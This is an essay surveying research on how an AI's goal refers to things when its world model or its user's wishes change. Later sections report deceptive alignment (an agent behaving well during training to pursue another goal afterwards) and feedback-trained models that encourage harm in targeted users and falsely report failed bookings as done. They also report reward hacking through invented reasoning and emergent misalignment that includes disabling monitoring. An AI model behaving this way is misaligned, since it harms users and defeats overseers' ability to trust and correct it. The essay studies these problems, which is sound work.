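A better model can also contain too many candidates for what a term refers to. Suppose an agent's goal is to produce as much water as possible, and it discovers that hydrogen has two stable isotopes. Nearly all the hydrogen in ordinary water is protium, but about one atom in 6,400 is deuterium, which has an extra neutron. Water made with deuterium, called heavy water, is about 11% denser than ordinary water, freezes at nearly 4 °C, and harms animals if it replaces much of the water in their bodies.

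The agent might decide that only light water or only heavy water is really water, or it might put 90% of its effort into light water and 10% into heavy water. If different parts of the agent favoured different kinds, it might waste effort converting one into the other and back.

On Putnam's account, the samples that fix what "water" refers to haven't changed, so there is still water, and XYZ from Twin Earth still doesn't count. But his test of sameness uses only the *important* physical properties, which leaves open whether the number of neutrons is one of them. The original samples don't help much either, because they contained both isotopes. Whether heavy water counts therefore depends on why the designers wanted water. A chemist may reasonably call it a kind of water, while someone filling a fish tank has good reason to exclude it.

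Arbital raises the same question about carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Carbon-14 counts as carbon under the definition in "Diamond maximizer", which allows a carbon nucleus to have any number of neutrons, but nobody could have written that clause in 1900. Arbital compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees. Once we think of people as having minds made of parts, we have to decide how to value a creature that has some of those parts. We would still have to make that decision if we knew more about chimpanzee brains, though the facts would inform it.

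An agent that is unsure what its goal covers behaves much like one with a mixed goal. Suppose one agent values a litre of heavy water at a tenth of a litre of light water. Another thinks there is a 10% chance that heavy water counts in full and a 90% chance that it doesn't count at all. Both rank every combination of L litres of light water and H litres of heavy water by L + 0.1H. They behave differently only when they can learn more about what the goal covers. The uncertain agent then has a reason to ask its designers what they meant, and to avoid converting all its light water into heavy water before they reply.

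### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal automatically. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, rules for how each action changes the state, and rules for what the agent observes in each state. The method looks for a map φ that matches each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a mixture of several. If U is the old goal's score for each old state, the new state s gets the score

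U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

summed over the old states o.

De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map, which runs from the old model to the new one. With both maps, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, work out there what an action would do, and translate the result back. This result should match the new model's own prediction as closely as possible, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures the disagreements with KL divergence and adds them up.

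His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map de Blanc found, with rounded values. The last column applies that map to a different goal, standing one square from the right-hand end.

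| New square | Matching old square | Score if the goal was old square 4 | Score if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder to translate because old square 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left, and these are different squares in the longer corridor. The map favours new square 4, which is one step from the right end, but the goal as originally stated doesn't establish that the designers meant that square.

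No map between these corridors is perfect. If the agent is in the middle of the new corridor and moves right, it will certainly reach square 4. Predicting the same move by way of the old model gives only a 36% chance of square 4, a 50% chance that the agent is already at the right-hand end, and a 14% chance that it is still in the middle.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and needs too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the search found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, and de Blanc reported the best of ten attempts.

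A more basic weakness is that the method compares only predictions. Suppose the old model includes a sealed box that holds either a diamond or a pebble, and nothing the agent can do or observe depends on which. A map that swaps the diamond and the pebble then gives the same predictions as one that doesn't, so the method might reverse the goal. It also matches every new state to something in the old model, so it cannot indicate that part of the old model was wrong.

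### Valuing things that may not exist

Two agents with different models can have the same problem even if neither model changes. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* describes it for a person and an AI that tries to help her. Wentworth treats the person as choosing the action a that maximises

E[u(Z) | a, M],

where M is her model of the world, Z stands for the latent variables in it, and u says how much she values them. She values trees and other people's happiness, which she infers from what she sees and hears.

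She also cares about the true values of these variables, which may differ from her estimates. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, she wants him to be living happily, even if she never finds out. An AI that relied on her estimates could go badly wrong. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives low ranks to worlds with news pictures of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

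The AI should aim at the true values of Z, but Z belongs to the person's model, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy, if there are no ghosts. A medieval doctor who wanted his patient's four humours in balance would present a similar problem. An AI that used the doctor's model might bleed the patient, but if it used modern medicine, it would find no humours to balance. In general, an AI that adopts the person's model also adopts the person's mistakes, while a better model may contain nothing that the person's values apply to.

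The doctor's case is fairly easy to resolve, because he wanted balanced humours for the sake of health, and the better model still includes health. Ghosts are a harder case when someone values their happiness for its own sake. If she learned there were no ghosts, she might stop lighting incense for her ancestors or keep doing it in their memory. Her old values may not determine which she would choose, and if they don't, the AI couldn't work out what to do by translating them more accurately.

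### Concepts that any good model would need

Most things people value are real patterns in the world, like trees, rather than fictions, like ghosts. Wentworth points out that you can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model of the world could discover that pattern and use it to make predictions. If every good model needs some of the same concepts, goals stated in those concepts should still apply when the model changes.

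Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and explain them with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. The theorem assumes that they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. It also assumes that each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the two parts, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known:

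P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The theorem is that Alice can be sure of calculating Λ_A from Λ_B, whichever latent variable Bob uses, exactly when Λ_A is a natural latent.

For example, suppose someone cuts a stone in half and sends the halves to two laboratories. The stone is either diamond or glass, and each laboratory can tell which. The halves have nothing else in common, since each has its own scratches. Alice thinks in terms of diamond and glass, and Bob thinks in terms of quantum fields. Bob's model has to explain why the two laboratories always agree about the material, so the part of his model that explains this must distinguish diamond from glass. Alice can therefore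 recover her concept from Bob's model.

Without redundancy, Alice's variable could also record the scratches on the left half, and she couldn't recover them from Bob's variable if it recorded only the material. Bob could also use one laboratory's complete readings as his latent variable, because they trivially account for any connection with the other laboratory's readings. So Alice's variable has to be recoverable from either set of readings alone.

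Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. When a gas is at equilibrium, any moderately large region of it reveals the temperature, and distant regions have almost nothing else in common. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent should therefore still be able to identify its goal in a quantum model.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, and on average the second batch of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

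These results make it more plausible that a goal could survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Children learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have likely meanings in mind, and researchers looking inside neural networks find concepts that people recognise. But the theorem's conditions are demanding, and a natural latent may not exist. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1 and match 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the only quantity you can determine with certainty from either one alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain why they usually match.

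Alice and Bob also have to make the same predictions, but only about X₁ and X₂. People usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something different, and Alice and Bob's theories can still differ about other things. Quantum and classical physics, for example, can agree about jewellers' tests and disagree about radiation. But the guarantee covers only the situations on which Alice and Bob agree, and an agent trying to make as much diamond as possible may end up outside them.

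An approximate guarantee, like a reward function with a low average error, can also fail if an agent seeks out the rare exceptions. If the two laboratories disagree about one stone in 1,000, either one's readings leave only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other's verdict, but an agent could still learn to produce only stones they disagree about.

The theorem also doesn't determine which natural concept a word refers to. If two glasses are filled from the same tank, each shows that the liquid is water, and with good instruments each also shows the same share of deuterium. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent contains everything that each part reveals on its own, so here it includes both facts. Bob can express "water" and "water with this much deuterium" equally well, so the isotope question remains open. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that agents still have to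 work out which words refer to which natural latents, which is again the qua problem, though with fewer candidates.

### Words that split

Diamonds and temperature are physical, but many goals for AI systems use words such as "honest" and "fair". Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that AI systems change what such words mean by changing the world in which people use them, so a fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world.

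Spizzirri's main examples are "transparency" and "consent". In the first, developers train a system to be transparent, meaning it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later, it becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could then mean clear explanation or faithful explanation. In the second, an assistant learns to get users' explicit approval before taking important actions. As the assistant becomes part of their lives, users grow to trust it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" could then mean explicit approval or approval free of manipulation.

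Spizzirri argues that the concept itself has changed here, so new training data would still use the old vocabulary. This differs from ordinary distribution shift, which developers can detect statistically and correct by retraining.

The cross between an apricot and a plum suggests a test for whether a description still fits. It no longer fits if a judge who knows every relevant fact about a new case still has to decide what the word should cover, such as whether "plum" should include the cross. If she can apply the standard she already had, only the cases have changed.

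| New case | Can the judge apply her old standard? |
|---|---|
| A detector flags a picture of an apricot | Yes, a picture isn't an apricot |
| A clear explanation misreports the system's reasoning | Usually, if she wanted to know how the system reached its answer |
| A user approves an action because the system has won his trust | Sometimes, but she may have to decide how much influence is too much |
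| A grower crosses an apricot with a plum | No, someone has to decide whether "apricot" covers it |

By this test, "transparency" is mostly a case of ordinary distribution shift. Clear explanations were faithful often enough in training that the system could learn to aim for clarity rather than faithfulness, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right instead of getting the coin. People gave clear but false accounts of their own reasons long before computers existed, so the distinction was there when the developers trained the system, contrary to Spizzirri's claim. The old vocabulary also seems adequate, since Spizzirri uses it to explain the difference. Retraining on explanations labelled as faithful or unfaithful could help. The harder problem is that the labellers can't see the system's reasoning, just as the people in the guarded diamond example can't directly check whether the diamond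 is still there.

"Consent" fits Spizzirri's argument better. The basic distinction is old here too, and English courts were setting aside gifts made under undue influence in the nineteenth century. But those courts dealt with priests, guardians and relatives, and their standards don't establish how much trust in a machine is too much. A judge could know everything about the user and the assistant and still have to set a new limit. Developers could then retrain the system on her decisions in the ordinary way, but they couldn't have worked out the limit beforehand by collecting more data.

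Spizzirri replies that retraining only replaces one fixed statement of values with a newer one, which also goes out of date. He recommends a system whose values, and the concepts behind them, develop continuously through its dealings with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build one. He also accepts that frequent updates may keep the gap between the statement and the world tolerable for limited, closely supervised tools. The harm from this gap seems to depend on how quickly somebody notices that a term no longer picks out what people meant by it. Until then, a system rewarded for clear explanations gets no extra reward for making them faithful.

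## Should a goal defined by people's wishes follow them when they change?

An assistant whose goal is "do what the user wants" can leave some hard cases to the user. For example, a user filling a fish tank can tell it that heavy water doesn't count as water. But "what the user wants" is also a description, and it may refer to something different after she learns more or changes her mind, possibly because of something the assistant did.

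### Apples and oranges

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person H if it is trying to do what H wants. He imagines an assistant that goes to the shop for apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. If "what H wants" is read *de dicto* (Latin for "about what is said"), the assistant's goal is to get whatever H wants, and it is pursuing that goal despite its mistake about which fruit H prefers. If the phrase is read *de re* ("about the thing"), it means the oranges, and the assistant isn't trying to get those.

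If H mentions the oranges, an assistant with the de dicto goal changes its shopping list. An assistant whose goal is simply to get oranges doesn't need to be told, but it will keep buying them after H starts wanting pears instead.

Christiano intends the de dicto reading. He argues that an assistant that knows more about H will serve her better but won't be any more *aligned*, because alignment concerns what it is trying to do. The de dicto goal also gives the assistant a reason to ask H about fruit when the choice matters enough to justify interrupting her. He accepts that the de re reading is defensible, but it would bring in problems he considers much less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

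A commenter objected that other researchers already used "aligned" for systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. If H was wrong about her own values and wanted something harmful, an assistant that helped her would be aligned in Christiano's sense but not in the other researchers'. "Reliably" also suggests that the assistant should bring home oranges. Christiano replied that "what H wants" meant some idealised version of her wishes, which is hard to define. The commenter answered that most people would take the phrase to mean what H currently thinks she wants. Christiano was willing to use the term "de dicto value alignment" where the difference mattered.

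Much of this dispute is about the meaning of a word, and using the longer phrase resolves that part. But if "wants" means idealised wants, the goal refers to something that H can't simply report and the assistant can't look up.

### Wishes about oneself

Some wishes are *de se* ("about oneself"), which means the wisher is part of their content. For example, if Alice wants to get home before dark, a robot that copied her wish as "I want to get home before dark" would go back to its charging station. Replacing "I" with "Alice" easily fixes this case.

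The repair is harder for the word "we". People mostly care about other people, and at least three goals would make them do so. They may care about humans in particular (de re), about any creature with some property that humans have (de dicto), or about their own kind, whichever kind that is (de se). An AI that learned values by watching people would see much the same behaviour in each case. It would look after other AIs if it copied the de se goal, and if it copied the de dicto goal, it might decide that some other creature had the property to a greater degree.

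The de se goal is arguably the most likely of the three in humans, since evolution would favour concern for one's own kind. But designers can give a machine a goal *about* people's wishes instead of copying those wishes into it. The "I" and "we" in the wishes then still refer to the people who have them.

An agent with such a goal can still leave a de se wish unfulfilled by helping too much. If Alice wants to write a novel, an assistant that writes it for her does not fulfill her wish, because she wanted to write it herself.

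### Changing the wish instead of meeting it

Suppose Alice has ten free evenings and wants to practise the cello. Her assistant can help her practise every evening, or it can introduce her to a quiz game that will hook her after one evening. The invented ratings below show how much she would value an evening of each.

| | Cello | Quiz game |
|---|---|---|
| Alice now | 6 | 1 |
| Alice once hooked | 2 | 9 |

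The assistant's choice depends on which Alice does the rating.

| Goal | Help with the cello | Introduce the game |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she wants on each evening | 10 × 6 = 60 | 1 + 9 × 9 = 82 |
| What she wants now | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

Introducing the game scores highest under the goal that follows Alice's wishes as they change and lowest under the goal fixed to her present ones. Over n evenings, the first goal gives 6n for the cello and 9n − 8 for the game, so the game scores higher from the third evening onwards. The assistant hasn't deceived Alice or taken control of its reward channel, and by the end she is getting what she wants.

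A fixed goal removes this temptation, but it also preserves any mistakes in her original wishes. Suppose Alice spends her evenings on the quiz game and thinks she would hate the cello, but one lesson would change her mind. We can represent this by swapping the two activities in the tables without changing any numbers. The fixed goal now keeps her at the game, and an assistant that gave her the lesson would look like a good teacher. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about its own example, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. The numbers alone therefore can't determine whether influence is acceptable.

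A goal can also fix the date of a wish without fixing the thing wished for. "Whatever Alice wanted on Monday" is still a description, and the assistant may have to find out what fits it. If it wrongly thinks she wanted apples, it can correct itself. It can't change what she wanted that day, although it could still tamper with the evidence. Such a goal lets the assistant correct its own mistakes about Alice's wishes, but not mistakes in the wishes themselves.

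### If people valued something terrible

Philosophers face a similar choice when they define value in terms of people's attitudes. David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, holds that our values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On a plain reading of this definition, if a drug in the water left everyone disposed to value cruelty, even on careful reflection, cruelty would be a value.

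Adding "actually" to the definition blocks this result. If values are what we are *actually* disposed to value, the definition refers to the dispositions we have in our world, so people who drank the drugged water would be valuing something bad. Lewis thinks this repair makes the worry harder to state but doesn't remove it. Had we been disposed to value cruelty all along, we could have used the same definition, including "actually", and cruelty would have counted as a value.

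That seems right, and Alice's assistant has the same problem if the wishes that set its goal were bad. Lewis's "ideal conditions" are meant to help with that, but someone has to decide which conditions are ideal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky ran into the same issue with his account of morality. Several philosophers told him that his view resembled rigid designation. He disagreed, because he took rigidity to mean that a word has a built-in referent, so anyone who used it differently would be mistaken. Readers correctly replied that rigidity, as Kripke defined it, concerns what one speaker's word picks out in different possible worlds, and that other speakers may use the same word for something else.

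One of the philosophers then restated the view to say that our idealised desires fix what "right" refers to, but the word refers to the things we desire, such as love and friendship. Murder would therefore still be wrong in a world where we wanted to commit it. Yudkowsky said this sounded good, but he wanted to put it without relying on the notion of reference. By then the disagreement was mostly about terminology. In the restated view, desires fix what "right" refers to much as the stick in Kripke's example fixes the length of a metre. An agent built this way would gain nothing by altering people's desires, since that wouldn't produce any more love or friendship.

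### Finding out a goal or choosing one

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child who can't decide between banking and medicine asks a parent and adopts whichever career the parent names. Becoming a banker is easier, so a child who has adopted that goal gets a reward of 10 for achieving it, while a child who has adopted medicine gets a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor.

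Write μ for the environment, which here includes what each parent would say, and h for the history of what the agent has done and observed. A learning process assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h). The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

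summed over the possible environments. A weaker condition is that the agent's policy can't change the reward function that it *expects* to end up with, averaged over the possibilities. Armstrong and colleagues call a process that meets this condition *unriggable*. Whether the child's process meets either condition depends on what the child knows about the parents.

| What the child knows | The learning process |
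|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | Uninfluenceable, since asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable, since the odds are even whomever the child asks, but the answer may differ |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable, since the child picks a career by picking a parent |

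Riggable processes can produce absurd choices. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by one point, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father, even though asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way, but that with a riggable one, there is always a relabelling of the reward functions that makes it do so.

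An agent can still have a reason to influence an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if its side loses instead. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

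Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid, with money just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father was one square away and the mother two, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. A counterfactual agent, of the kind Everitt and colleagues analysed, had the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

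| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either one equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to walk over and ask her before her answer counts. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither. Its goal stays half "banker", and it takes the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

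Armstrong and colleagues show that the counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody *will* write in an envelope within the hour can write that function itself. It can't affect the function if the instruction instead refers to what somebody wrote there an hour *ago*, or to what somebody *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on.

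A goal can be uninfluenceable and still be wrong. A child who became a banker whatever the parents said would have an uninfluenceable goal. The method also needs a default for the imagined world, and in the experiment the mother's answer counted only because the researchers chose a default of going to her. For Alice, the natural default is a world without the assistant. But if she would have stayed with the quiz game in that world, this goal would rule out the cello lesson.

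### Which version of the person counts?

Carroll and colleagues describe the general problem by letting a person's reward function depend on a state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. If one policy is best according to every θ she could reach, the designer can choose that policy. Otherwise the designer has to decide which values of θ should count when judging policies, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide.

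| Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| The person at the start | Locks in her early wishes |
| The person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her to improve on that |
| The person at each moment, if her wishes develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
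| The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and some influence works in one step |
| One version that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

For the first answer, they prove a general form of the quiz game result. Their theorem covers cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the best long-run average rating is higher after the change than without it, making the change is optimal over a long enough period. In Alice's case, the best average is 9 after the change and 6 without it.

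A shorter planning horizon would protect Alice, since an assistant that planned only for tonight would choose the cello. But a shorter horizon can also increase the incentive for other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a website more attention today but loses its readers' trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Fixing the goal to a person's initial wishes has stranger effects than preserving their mistakes. In one example, an AI is able to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one when the AI learns his wishes, it keeps him that way and draws him back in if he drifts away. Retraining the AI on his latest wishes may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

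In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant whose goal is fixed to that ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and he then finds that he hates it. So although an assistant can't meet a fixed goal just by changing someone's wishes, it may still change them by pursuing the goal.

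The last answer in the table is the most cautious. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total rating according to θ and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The trouble is that "every reachable θ" includes people who would exist only if the AI created them. Suppose that without her assistant Alice would read in the evenings, which she would rate at 4 now and 3 if she were hooked on the game. Helping her with the cello raises her present rating from 4 to 6. But the hooked Alice would rate it at 2, below reading, so the rule forbids it, although she will never exist if the assistant sticks to the cello.

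Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. Their examples show that each rule can fail, but they don't show that failures are common. Most of the rules give the same result for a person whose wishes barely change.

### Having a goal or pointing to one

Designers may not get to choose among these readings, because training determines what a system ends up pursuing. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways the trainers' objective can get into a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Training can build the trainers' objective into the system's own goal (*internalisation*), or the system can learn what its trainers are selecting for as one more fact about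 the world (*modelling*).

A system that models the trainers' objective may also have a goal that *points to* that model, so that it pursues whatever it believes the objective to be. This resembles a de dicto goal, while an internalised goal resembles a de re one. Suppose the developers of a medical chatbot decide it should stop recommending doses. A chatbot that has internalised their old aim will keep recommending them until someone retrains it. A chatbot whose goal points to their aim could stop as soon as it learned of the decision. But it would also act on any mistake in its model of the developers, and it might have a reason to influence what they want.

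A system could also know the trainers' objective without having it as a goal in either way. Hubinger and colleagues describe a grid where the trainers want an agent to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training covers only the first two runs, and if the agent goes to B in either, the trainers' method replaces its goal. The agent therefore reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A in both training runs first. They call this strategy *deceptive alignment*.

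The example assumes that the agent knows all of this and cares about later runs, so it shows that such behaviour could benefit the agent, but not that training tends to produce it. Still, three kinds of agent would go to A in the first two runs: one that had internalised the trainers' goal, one that aimed for whatever the trainers wanted, and one that was waiting to pursue a different goal.

### Models trained on users' approval

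Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations beforehand. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

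Only some of what the model learned involved changing users' wishes. In therapy-style conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage this existing wish. In conversations where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead and give good ratings afterwards. The researchers concede that this set-up was unrealistic. When a booking tool failed, the model often claimed the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. If the user then gave up on the trip, they would no longer want a ticket.

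In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and harmfully encouraged them, while treating the rest properly. Such behaviour is hard to catch by sampling. If a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of missing all of them. The trained model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

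The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model talked users out of wanting to book instead, because that was now the easier way to get a good rating.

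When the researchers let a model trained on the therapy conversations write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, this result suggests a risk in aiming at what people would *ideally* want, since almost any advice can be defended in those terms.

Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under this training. The main weakness of the evidence is that the users were simulated, and their reactions came partly from the researchers' own prompts. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study in which models trained on human feedback misled real people on lower-stakes questions, and they argue that a small minority of easily influenced users is enough for the problem to arise. Such a minority seems plausible, but only studies with real users could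 measure how large it is and how strongly it would react.

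## How well do goals given to language models hold in new situations?

Developers give language models goals through written descriptions of the behavior they want and rewards for passing automatic checks, as well as through users' approval. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether these goals hold when the situation changes, and in some tests they clearly did.

### Where a language model's goals come from

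A language model first learns to predict text by people and fictional characters with many different goals. Developers then train it to play one part, usually a helpful assistant. They can describe that part in a *system prompt*, a message placed before the conversation, or in a longer statement of principles, such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. These texts affect behaviour only as far as training has taught the model to act on them.

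Much of that training uses rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of reward.

| Source of reward | What earns a high reward | How a model can get it without doing the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | An answer that a reward model predicts people will prefer | Write in a confident tone |
| AI feedback | An answer that another language model prefers | Play to that model's tastes |
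| Automatic checks | A correct final answer, or code that passes its tests | Guess the answer and invent the reasoning |

Wang and colleagues trace all these failures to what they call *compression*, in which the evaluator reduces the many things people want from an answer to one number. A valid proof and an invented one may then get the same score, and the invented one is often easier to produce. Strong optimisation pushes the model towards answers whose flaws don't lower the score. If developers keep retraining the evaluator alongside the model, the two may also converge on errors that neither exposes.

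The survey calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of this compression, which seems too strong. A program that checks a formal proof line by line also compresses it to a pass or a fail, but an invalid proof doesn't pass. Compression does harm only when good and bad answers get the same score and the model can produce the bad ones.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Written principles, unlike numerical rewards, raise the question of whether a model's words refer to anything. A developer who writes "be honest" is referring to honesty, but a model that has learned only from text may not be referring to anything when it writes "honest".

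In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine that ants crawling through sand trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" by chance, and that a student called Luke texts it to a friend after reading that sentence and nothing else about Peano. The ants' pattern is meaningless, but Luke's message is false, because it was Gödel who proved this. The message can be false only if "Peano" refers to Peano. As in Kripke's examples, the word's history connects it to the man, even though Luke's one substantial belief about him is wrong.

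Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model may be more like Luke than like the ants. The model receives only text, but the people who wrote that text used words that already referred to things. Putnam's examples support this view, since people can refer to elms even if they can't tell them from beeches. If speakers can refer to things they haven't experienced, a model's lack of experience doesn't show that its words fail to refer.

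They leave the question open. A model might also need to belong to a community of speakers and to intend, in some minimal sense, to use words as that community does. They warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things without thinking about reference. They also imagine Izzy, a person isolated since birth who knows the world only through a text screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy has human intentions, so his case shows only that isolation doesn't prevent reference.

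Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history can't determine its referent by itself. The history explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not XYZ, since there was no XYZ around when people used the word. But wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve this, because what they count as water depends on their purpose, as the case of heavy water showed.

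Kripke's own account also requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they learned it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

His oxygen example is another form of the qua problem, and it shows that causal contact is not enough. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that the history of "water" includes what earlier speakers meant by it, which was the liquid. The only remaining doubt would then be whether a model adopts that meaning or just repeats the word.

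Whether a language model's words refer has little effect on whether its goal holds. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference is easy, and a model can refer to honesty even if it is badly wrong about what honesty is or has no tendency to be honest. If Ostertag's doubts are justified, the developers' own words still refer, so we can still ask whether the model's behaviour meets their standard. Even *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* allows that people can gain knowledge from those outputs.

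*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary network called SmartCredit that gives Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in facts outside the network, such as its training history. But SmartCredit learned by matching the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Even if "550" is about Lucie's creditworthiness, the network will repeat any mistake the assessors made consistently. Someone still has to test a model to find out how it behaves in new cases.

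### When bad behaviour spreads

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far outside that set, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a largely university-based study, produced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using only unpopular tastes in art. The model's average score rose from 0.03 to 0.49 across four measures: errors on factual questions, harmful answers to open questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague.

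The damage was easy to undo. After a further 2,000 harmless examples, the average was between 0.05 and 0.08. Results were similar whether these examples contained correct medical advice, correct financial advice, general knowledge, or practice at recognising the model's own writing. Giving the harmless examples *before* the bad ones protected models less reliably. With the open model Qwen2.5-32B, giving correct advice first sometimes made the later misalignment worse.

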